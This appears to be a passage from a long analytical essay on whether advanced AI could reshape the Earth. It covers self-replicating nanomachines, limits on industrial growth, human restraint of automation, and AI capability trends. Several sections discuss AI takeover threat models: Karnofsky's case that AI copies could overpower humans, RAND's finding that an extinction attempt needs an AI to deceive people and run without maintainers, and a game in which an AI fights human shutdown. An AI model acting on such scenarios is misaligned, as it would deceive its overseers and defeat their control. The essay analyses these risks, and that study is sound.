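A cell-sized machine that could copy itself from common materials would need almost no industry to start with. Its builder would have to make only one, and the copies could then build the rest. Intelligence comes closer to being enough on this route than on any other, because most of the difficulty is in finding a working design and making the first machine.

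### Drexler's proposal

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed such machines, which he called molecular assemblers, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would press a reactive molecule against an exact spot on the object it was building, so that a chemical bond formed only there. Chemists usually mix trillions of molecules and let them collide at random, which gives them much less control over where each reaction happens. Drexler's approach is usually called atomically precise manufacturing.

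Drexler later described a factory that would fit on a desk. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), an exchange of letters, he writes that it would contain computers, conveyors and positioning devices of many sizes, but no living cells or roaming robots. The smallest devices would join molecules, larger ones would join the resulting parts, and the factory could make more factories.

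Small machines work quickly because their parts don't have far to move. If a metre-long arm takes a second to cross its workspace, an arm a millionth as long takes a millionth of a second at the same speed. A factory full of such tiny arms could therefore make about a million times as much per kilogram of machinery as one with metre-long arms. According to Freitas, Drexler calculated that such a factory could make its own weight in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, one gram could grow to a trillion tonnes, about the weight of everything people have built, in 60 doublings, or 17 hours. Shortages of energy and materials would stop the growth long before then, but starting with so little machinery would not be much of a disadvantage.

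### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He argued that to control a reaction, an assembler would need fingers to hold all the atoms involved. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so a machine has to hold only the molecule. Enzymes already work without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins.

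Smalley then asked how an assembler could use anything like an enzyme. He said that enzymes need water, and that living things can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals. Without water, he argued, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to discover for centuries. Drexler answered that conveyors could bring the molecules together instead, and that holding them in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a step still gave the wrong product, the designer could choose different conditions or make something else.

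Smalley was not persuaded. He thought pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, but neither man could show in 2003 how many reactions would work reliably.

### Patterns of eighteen atoms

Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, have since started on the list. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they pressed pairs of carbon atoms onto chosen sites on a silicon surface, in a vacuum at −269°C and without water or enzymes.

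| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Their largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms. These reactions usually went as intended, which is the opposite of what Smalley expected.

Success depended on preparing the surface first. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), at the same company, worked on unprepared silicon and got the result they wanted only about 40 to 60% of the time, which limited them to about five planned steps in a row (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*). They then switched to a different tool molecule, which removed silicon atoms in all 163 attempts.

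Even a high success rate may be too low for a large machine. If each step works 97% of the time, the chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is only about 5%. Freitas estimates that the simplest self-copying assembler would contain about 70 million atoms. To have an even chance of completing just a million steps without a mistake, its builder would need an error rate below one in 1.4 million. The 163 successes are too few to show whether the new tool is close to that reliable, since they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

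A real machine could tolerate some errors and repair others, as cells do, and Blue and colleagues have already removed stray silicon atoms from their work. But the experiments relied on a laboratory microscope and on tools that chemists had made in the ordinary way. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article about the company's results, points out that they do not amount to a molecular assembler.

### What living cells prove

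Every living cell shows that self-copying machinery can be this small. According to Freitas, the fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes. Binder writes that some algae and cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, double within a couple of hours in good conditions.

These rates never last. A bacterium that kept doubling every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but it soon runs out of food. Algae shade one another when crowded, and many small animals eat them. In much of the open ocean they run short of iron, although light and water are plentiful.

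The same problem would slow down artificial machines. Some of the designs Freitas examined are about 8% sulphur by weight, while living matter is about 0.2% sulphur. Such a machine would have to process about 40 times its own weight in living matter to get enough sulphur for one copy. A designer could reduce this delay by using other elements, but not by making the machine's arms faster.

Fast-growing cells also can't do much of what industry requires. Binder notes that algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances. Trees can hold up large structures, but they take years to reproduce.

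Building a cell from separate parts is difficult even though biologists have living ones to copy. In July 2026, a team at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, which Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) describes as the first cell built from non-living parts to grow, copy its DNA and divide. It isn't alive, because the researchers must constantly supply it with food and with ribosomes taken from bacteria.

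SpudCells falter after five divisions, when only about 30% of them still have a complete set of genes, according to Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*. The share would fall that far if about a fifth of the complete cells lost one or more genes at each division. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford who did not work on the project, told Youmshajekian that researchers are still "pretty far away from something that's fully self-replicating".

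### Calculation or laboratory work

Bostrom expected molecular manufacturing to follow quickly once human brain power stopped limiting progress, and Yudkowsky has long held a similar view about superintelligence. Forethought also mentions that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before robots have multiplied.

Drexler's own account suggests a slower path. He wrote in 2003 that nanofactories would take a "multistage systems engineering effort", in which each generation of molecular machines gives researchers the control they need to build the next. Future Timeline (2026) calls applications of the Ottawa experiments a distant goal. Damian Allis, one of the company's chemists, had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before he could report a result, and by then 40 years had passed since Drexler's book.

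Those 40 years are weak evidence of how long AI would take, because few people were working on the problem. The experiments are better evidence. Blue and colleagues designed their improved tool after calculating which chemical bond was likely to break first, and it worked as they hoped. With the earlier tool, the strengths of two competing bonds differed by less than 1%, which made the outcome hard to predict. A better theorist with more computing power could probably settle many such cases without an experiment, since the physics is known and each reaction involves few atoms.

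Self-copying would require a very large number of these predictions to be right, including those about how the parts behave together. AI systems that design proteins can learn from decades of measurements, but researchers have recorded only hundreds of mechanical reactions of this kind. Superintelligence could plausibly turn decades of work into years, but building a working replicator straight from calculations would require far more accurate predictions than anyone has demonstrated.

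### How quickly small machines could multiply

Forethought describes three stages of industrial growth. In the last, nanotechnology, it expects manufacturers to keep making machines smaller because small things are quicker to build. Smaller machines have more surface for their weight, so they can take in material faster. Shrinking a cube to a thousandth of its width gives it a thousand times as much surface per kilogram.

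Forethought uses living things to estimate how short the doubling time could become:

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Forethought's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria | Hours | Perhaps too simple to go on to build complex machines |
| Fruit flies | Days | Have brains, but can't follow arbitrary instructions |
| Rats | About six weeks | A more cautious comparison |

Forethought concludes from this that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that complicated things can reproduce this quickly, but robots would also have to make things like lathes and computer chips, which rats don't need. Forethought's other method, which extrapolates from how costs fall as production grows, gives doubling times from a few days to less than a second, a range too wide to be much help.

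Binder starts from energy instead. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and cables, as larger ones do, so their power supply would still take weeks to double. If each machine did all its work where the sunlight fell, the main limit would be the thickness of its solar panel. Binder calculates that a solar power system without storage or long cables could generate the energy used to make it in 1.7 days, versus 10.4 days with them. He therefore can't rule out a doubling time of several days on energy grounds, but this doesn't show that anyone could build such machines.

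*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) points out that real machines also wear out or switch to other work. A machine that makes only one copy before it breaks merely replaces itself, but if every machine makes three, the population takes only about 14% longer to double than if none ever broke. Diverting machines to useful work slows growth more than wear does, because a machine that is building a house isn't making another machine.

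### Waste heat and detection

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas considers an extreme case in which machines turn all living matter into copies of themselves. He asks how quickly this could happen before waste heat made the Earth too hot. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, so the shortest time depends on how much warming the machines cause:

time = energy released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates − sunlight it absorbs)

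The Earth radiates heat at a rate of 4πR²εσT⁴, where R is its radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Freitas puts the mass of living matter at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. In his model, warming the surface by 4°C lets the Earth radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbs from the Sun. At that rate, radiating the released energy would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months.

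Faster copying would produce more heat. By the same formula, finishing in 16 days would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Freitas concludes that fast replicators would be detectable by their heat, while slower ones would leave more time to respond. New plant growth would also replace some of what slow machines consumed. Freitas recommends continuous infrared monitoring by satellite and direct sampling of soil, sea and air.

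These times depend heavily on his assumptions. Bar-On and colleagues' newer estimate of the carbon in living things is half of Freitas's, which would halve the 20 months. Drexler thinks machines might in theory use 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would release a thousand times less heat, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. For comparison, plants and other organisms that live on sunlight use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take up.

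Heat also gives a late warning when growth is exponential. If a population doubles at a steady rate, about half of the total heat it releases comes from the last doubling and 99.9% from the last ten. Monitors would therefore have to find small hot spots long before the average temperature rose.

Finding replicators would help only if people could also stop them. Freitas and Merkle think defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the computer scientist Bill Joy objected to Freitas's proposed defence. Joy had already warned in *Wired* that a protective shield of tiny machines might itself attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body.

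The heat limit would also apply to someone with good intentions. Turning every forest into a better one would release just as much heat if it took as much energy per kilogram.

### Why copying is not control

Drexler warned in 1986 that self-copying machines able to wipe out life might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". They could outcompete plants without making anything of value. Uncontrolled replicators would therefore damage and displace living things far more easily than they would produce a result that someone had chosen.

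Copying multiplies the number of machines but adds no information about what each should do. If a planner wants marsh in one field and forest in the next, identical machines have to receive different instructions or detect where they are. Living things show this is possible, since one fertilised egg can grow into an oak with roots, bark and leaves in the right places. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to produce that process, and the process shapes only a single tree, not the mixture of species in a forest.

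Replicators that vary also compete with one another. Henderson (2026) reports in *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch* that even SpudCell variants do so. Suppose a population of machines cleans polluted soil, and one in a million loses this ability and copies itself 10% faster as a result. The machines that no longer clean would be as common as the useful ones after about 200 generations, which is less than seven months at one generation a day. Australia's myxoma virus became milder in much the same way.

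Machines don't have to evolve this way. An engineer could make them check their instructions for errors and stop if they found any, or send the instructions from a central computer so that no machine could copy itself on its own. Freitas calls the second kind of design inherently safe. He also thinks machines able to consume every kind of living matter are highly unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be so hard to design.

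Well-controlled machines could help a planner a great deal. Billions of small sensors could measure soil, water and insects every day, and the machines could make the frequent small corrections that a chaotic food web needs. The planner would still have to know which corrections to make.

The safeguards would also remove part of the advantage of starting small. Machines that depend on special materials or outside instructions can work only where someone supplies those things. To use such machines across a continent, their owner would need factories, transmitters and access to the land.

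## Human consent, resistance and dependence

Factories, transmitters and land have owners today, and people run and repair nearly every machine that can alter the Earth. An AI system that planned to move a river would need people to lend, sell or drive the excavators.

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, an essay by the researcher Alex Flint, starts from the observation that every powerful system so far has used humans as building blocks. If everyone who worked for the courts vanished, nobody would deliver a summons. Google's search engine can answer a single query without help, but it would soon fail without the people who maintain its software, data centres and power supply. The Curiosity rover on Mars can do a few things on its own, but it influences the future only through the humans who study its data.

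Flint thinks a powerful system without human parts would improve much faster. Engineers improve aeroplanes and phones by trying small changes and keeping the ones that work. They can't do this with human minds, which are part of every powerful system today. Once they can improve every part of a system, whoever uses it will probably gain power within years or decades. Flint argues that humanity's past gains in power have raised the risk of extinction, so another rapid gain would be dangerous even if people never lost control of the machines.

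That last step is based on a single history, and power has also removed some dangers, such as smallpox. But the argument does not depend on what machines want or how quickly they become intelligent.

Removing the people from a system would also remove their ability to refuse orders. Flint says the people inside a system usually can't influence it or shut it down, which is true of one clerk but less true of many people acting together. In August 1991, a coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within three days, partly because troops did not storm the Russian parliament. An army of obedient robots would have stormed it if the coup's leaders had ordered it to.

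The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power and predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. This could happen even with very capable machines, but only if their owners keep paying for supervision when they could save money by removing it.

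### Automation and rivalry between states

Binder doubts that governments could prevent full automation for long. If one American state banned robots, factories would open in the next. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the technology, and the reward for breaking the agreement would never go away. Binder adds that military power depends on industry. He estimates that production would double about once a year, so a two-year head start would give a country about four times its rival's production.

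The same arithmetic suggests that restraint could work if rivals respond quickly, because a country that breaks an agreement gains only what it can build before they do. At one doubling a year, three months of cheating would give it a lead of about 19%, compared with 300% after two years. Mines, power stations and robot factories are large and take time to build, so rivals might well notice them early. An agreement therefore looks more feasible than Binder suggests, if governments are willing to act on what they see.

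People have also held back from other valuable technologies. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, discusses three cases, and *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, gives rough estimates of what was at stake.

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and activists opposed the necessary experiments |
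| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, bans and costly safety rules |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethical objections, enforced by review boards |

Regulators had reason to be cautious, because they take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Restrictions also left engineers with fewer nuclear plants to build, and so fewer chances to find cheaper and safer designs. As a result, nuclear power stayed expensive and even fewer companies wanted to build it.

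These cases are weaker evidence than the large sums make them seem, because it is unclear who could have collected the money. A vaccine maker would not have earned trillions of dollars by finishing a month sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason for doubt, and expects the owners of AI to keep more of the value it creates. AI may also be harder to regulate than nuclear power, because a data centre that trains an AI model can look much like one that updates a search engine.

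Weapons are a better test of Binder's argument, because governments have a direct reason to get them before their rivals do. In *The history, epistemology, and strategy*, an essay on technological restraint, Matthijs Maas reports that countries delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many people at the time thought were inevitable, including radiological and weather weapons. But countries can give up a weapon of uncertain value more easily than an industry that can double every year.

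Some people are already trying to restrain AI. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes the launch of the AI Resist List, a collaborative project that challenges the idea that AI can't be stopped. Governments have also interfered with profitable systems. In 2026, the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A delay of several years therefore seems achievable. Restraint lasting decades is much less certain, because it would have to hold in every country with enough industry to start.

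### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Automation could also reduce people's influence over their own governments. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who get their money from oil can more easily ignore the public, and he warns that full automation could put every government in that position.

Oil has not had this effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it remained one. The institutions in place before automation may therefore matter a lot.

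People who control something essential to AI, such as computer chips, would have a strong bargaining position, but this would not necessarily protect everyone else. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that if several identical groups can supply the same thing, competition drives their reward down to what they would get without a deal. A group that controls the whole supply can demand much more, but others benefit only if that group chooses to share.

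### Outnumbering people

AI systems might also take control against people's will. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that they could do this without being smarter than humans. He discusses only whether they could succeed if they worked together, not why they would try.

Developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky uses estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. If they started at 300 million and doubled every year, they would outnumber humans in less than five years.

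Karnofsky answers several objections:

- **AI systems have no bodies.** He replies that billions of skilled people on another planet would be a threat even if they could act only through the internet.
- **People could switch off the servers.** He agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but doubts that it would prevent one.
- **Different AI systems would keep one another in check.** This wouldn't help if they all had different goals from humans and worked together.
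- **People would see warning signs.** Civil wars have warning signs too, but they can still break out quickly once rebels think they can win.

The reply about bodies is only partly convincing, because people on another planet would still need someone or something on Earth to act for them. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed some 300 million people in India. They relied on Indian soldiers, police and clerks, and British rule became much harder to sustain when Indians withdrew their cooperation. A small group can therefore control a large population if enough people obey it. Even hundreds of millions of AI copies would have little power without people or machines to act for them, so they would gain much more from robots or human helpers than from another hundred million copies.

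People would be less able to switch off the servers if essential services stopped with them. If AI systems ran hospitals, power grids and food deliveries, shutting them all down could kill many people. That dependence would protect the AI systems, just as AI systems' dependence on humans now protects people.

Karnofsky's strongest assumption is that the systems would cooperate against humanity. His argument is about future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If Karnofsky is right about future systems, human-level intelligence would be enough to displace humanity, and the number of copies and machines would matter more than how intelligent each one was.

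### Clean water and local politics

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks people overestimate intelligence because they underestimate institutions. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he describes a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI company suggested that AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama objects that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, and workers at the water authority fear for their jobs. Business owners don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices.

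A superintelligent machine could do more about these problems than Fukuyama allows. He concludes that it might understand them but would have no way to overcome them. Suppose new pipes would be worth $100 million a year to residents and would cost workers and shopkeepers $20 million. A planner could offer the losers $30 million and leave everyone better off, but they would have to trust the government to keep paying after the pipes are in the ground. A smarter planner could design better payments but could not make them trust the government.

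Some cities have solved the problem. In the 1990s, the engineer Ek Sonn Chan took over the failing water authority in Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia. He removed dishonest staff and made powerful customers pay their bills, and within about fifteen years nearly the whole city had running water all day. He needed foreign money and the government's backing as well as good judgement. Skilled people can therefore overcome political obstacles, like those that delayed the end of polio, but they also need some authority.

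Fukuyama's obstacles also apply mainly to planners who need consent. China's government moved more than a million people to build the Three Gorges Dam. An AI system with its own machines and weapons would have even less reason to negotiate with a water authority. Institutions are therefore a good reason to expect slow change while AI systems work through people, but that reason weakens once AI systems can act without them.

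### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

A stronger party doesn't always conquer a weaker one. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves usually leave the young alone and hunt rodents nearby. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but swimmers find it easier to keep away from them. People mostly ignore plankton. AI systems might similarly trade with humans, avoid them or ignore them, and greater ability would make it easier for them to avoid a conflict as well as to win one.

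These examples are reassuring about deliberate attacks, but less so about the loss of land. Farmland covers a little over a third of all land, and many wild species lost their habitat to it although nobody set out to attack them. Counting only the species that now live peacefully beside humans also makes coexistence look safer than it was, because it omits those that went extinct.

The economic argument that people and AI would both benefit from trade relies on comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at every task, computing power is limited, so it may be more profitable to leave some tasks to humans. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who makes this argument but notes an exception. Suppose a person's work is worth $100 a day, but the energy and land that keep the person alive could run an AI system whose work is worth $1,000 a day. The person can still do useful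 work, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, because the system's operator can outbid the person for food and energy.

Mohseni models this as a bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Human welfare is

1 − e^(−sx)

where x is the share of resources that people get and s measures how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1. If AI raises s to 4, people need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. An AI system that doesn't care about people would accept this only if

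output it would lose without human help + damage humans could do to it > share that humans need

with the first two amounts measured as fractions of its full output. The table assumes that people need a quarter of the resources, and that this is also enough to keep them working.

| Output lost without human help | Damage humans could do | Total | Could humans keep a quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40% | Yes |
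| 10% | 20% | 30% | Yes |
| 10% | 2% | 12% | No |

The last row shows what happens if the AI system's output grows tenfold while the damage humans could do stays the same. Even in the first two rows, people might not get their quarter. An AI system in a strong bargaining position would give them only enough to keep them working, much as an employer with plenty of applicants can pay low wages.

An AI system that cared about people might give them more. In Mohseni's model, the weight it would have to put on human welfare is at least

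κx ÷ (κx + 0.63)

where κ is the amount the system can produce for its own goals with all the resources, and 0.63 is human welfare before AI. If people need a quarter of the resources, the weight is 28% when κ is 1 and 98% when κ is 100. As Mohseni notes, such percentages depend on the units. They also assume that the system always has a use for more resources. If human needs shrank as fast as the system's abilities grew, the required weight would stop rising.

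Mohseni accepts that an indifferent AI system would leave people no worse off if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything they have. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI system that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. But a system that could always use more land and energy would eventually compete with people for both. Mohseni's model can't show that AI systems will come to need humans less, because it assumes this. American horses and mules became less needed as tractors and motor vehicles took over their work, and their numbers fell by more than half.

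Cooperation may also fail before AI systems become independent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a simple game in which human authorities decide whether to trust an AI system or shut it down, while the system decides whether to cooperate or fight. Both sides can cooperate if the system expects to lose by fighting, but if it expects to gain, conflict is the only stable outcome because humans will try to shut it down first. The threat of a shutdown can make fighting more attractive to the system.

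A binding promise could in principle avoid this, but a party that is growing stronger can't easily promise to keep to today's terms. Mohseni therefore argues that people should secure commitments while they can still halt the development of more independent AI. Laws could also help, but someone would have to enforce them. If another AI system did so, people would depend on how much that system cared about them.

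### RAND's study of human extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study that tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine three dangers that people already take seriously. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, but didn't estimate how likely it was to try. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusions.

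| Scenario | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | The team could not rule out extinction or say whether it was likely |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | This could cause extinction, but how AI would contribute is unclear |

The explosions in a nuclear war would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and spread out. Vermeer also thinks the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would leave some places habitable, though industry can make much stronger greenhouse gases.

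The team found that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the goal of causing it;
2. control of important physical systems;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not discover its plan in time;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The fourth is Flint's point about building blocks. If a disaster killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI system would probably stop working before it could reach the last survivors. This dependence gives an AI system that has the goal of surviving a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until machines can replace them. It offers less protection from a system that makes a mistake or has no goal of surviving.

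Extinction is also a strict standard. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would not meet it, and neither would permanent rule by machines. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI system could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

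The objection is good, but the figure of 0.01% makes conquest look too easy. Germany had already invaded with a large army and was threatening to bomb other cities, so the Dutch were responding to much more than the deaths in Rotterdam. An AI system would need comparable strength to make such a threat believable. In a discussion of the Observatory's article, one reader defended RAND for deliberately limiting its study to extinction. The study is useful evidence about how hard it would be to kill everyone quickly, but weak evidence about how hard it would be to take control.

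### How much change would be fatal

In RAND's scenarios, an AI system would have to intend human extinction to cause it, because killing every survivor takes persistent effort. But an AI system could also cause extinction without intending it, by taking the land and energy that people need to live. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI systems that gain political control and then build an economy that doesn't need humans. They start to use living things, including people, as fuel and raw material, and have no other particular plan for the biosphere.

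The solar panels described earlier roughly illustrate how this could happen through growth alone. At 40 watts per square metre, panels across the whole Sahara would supply about 370 terawatts. An industry that started at today's energy use of 20 terawatts and doubled every year would need all of that after a little over four years. The world's cropland, about 1.6 billion hectares, could supply at most another 640 terawatts, so if the industry spread there next, it would cover all of it in less than another year and a half.

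In practice, the industry could use other deserts, the sea or nuclear power first, and people would presumably object. The calculation also leaves out the effects on the climate, which could cause serious harm before the panels reached any farmland. But it shows that an industry might go from leaving farmers alone to taking all their fields with little warning, even if nobody had decided what the rest of the Earth should look like.

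Environmental damage could be fatal to humans even without competition for land. *Extinction of the human species* reviews possible causes, including climate change, environmental degradation, nuclear weapons and AI. An industry that released enough heat could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, but its owners would have to keep expanding it for years after the harm became obvious.

The example of ten fields, each of which can be forest, marsh, pasture or crops, shows how these outcomes compare with a chosen configuration. Suppose the people who live there need at least three fields of crops to survive. About 551,000 of the 1,049,000 possible maps have fewer than three, so the people would starve in more than half of them. By Yudkowsky's measure, bringing about any map in which they starve takes less than 1 bit of optimisation, compared with 20 bits for one exact map.

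Matching one exact map also requires learning how each field responds and continually correcting it, while leaving too little cropland requires success only until the food runs out. The count does not include resistance, which could be the hardest part because farmers would defend their fields. An AI system might therefore need a great deal of power to take the land, even though it would not need to know how to manage a forest.

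## What AI systems can do now and what they still lack

An AI system that took all the farmland would soon starve the engineers who run its power stations. It could keep running only if machines did the work of those engineers and of the miners, chip makers and repair crews that its computers depend on.

People use the term "artificial general intelligence" so loosely that it is hard to use it to discuss how close machines are to this power. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described a conference panel of about ten people. Seven or eight of them expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can do. Eight also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked some of them how both could be true, they switched to a much weaker idea of general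 intelligence.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) defines clearer thresholds by imagining that an industry suddenly lost either its people or its machines. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce at least a little without people. It reaches parity when losing the machines would do more harm than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

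In the table, output with both people and machines is 100. The farming figures are Cotra's estimates, and the other rows are invented examples.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Under 10 |
| Just past adequacy | 1 | 20 |
| Just past parity | 55 | 50 |
| Just past supremacy | 101 | 5 |

In farming, machines are enormously useful without being adequate. According to Cotra, no major industry has reached even the first of the three thresholds. Chess has passed all three, because a human partner costs money and adds nothing to a good chess program.

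Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run AI systems, including chip plants, the factories that make their equipment, and power stations. When she published the milestones in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, she expected research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more year. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of another group's forecasts, gives her date for research parity as early 2030.

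| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028 | After research supremacy |
| Parity | About 2030 | Once companies have installed enough AI systems and robots |
| Supremacy | About 2031 | Last of the six |

Production comes later because it needs physical skills and a great many machines. Cotra expects automated research to produce systems that can learn new skills, such as controlling a robot, from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks the remaining work would then mainly be manufacturing robots and putting AI in charge of them.

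In April, Cotra thought AI systems had probably not reached adequacy at AI research. She expected AI agents to get stuck within weeks if they had to carry on without any human researchers. She added that she could be wrong, and that nobody would easily notice when the systems reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it.

### How long a task AI can finish

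To measure a model's time horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours and 17 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, it was only 25 minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours takes just over four doublings, or about 15 months at that rate, which matches the time between the two measurements. METR changed its set of tasks in between, though, so the two horizons aren't strictly comparable.

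Succeeding half the time is not enough to run a power station. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If h is its time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

With a horizon of 40 hours, the model could do 13-hour tasks with 80% success, but only 35-minute tasks with 99% success and tasks of about three and a half minutes with 99.9% success. These estimates may be too high, because the same formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of 44 minutes at 80% success, when the actual figure is 25 minutes. Engineers can make the work more reliable by having other systems check it, as long as those systems notice the mistakes.

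METR's horizons may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of model ability. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so horizons in real work would lag METR's by 18 months if both grew at the same rate. But Naam reports that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October.

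### Work that needs judgement

Models do best when a program can check the answer. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, people had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. In an earlier METR trial, which Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, AI tools made software developers slower.

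Models are still weak at tasks where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

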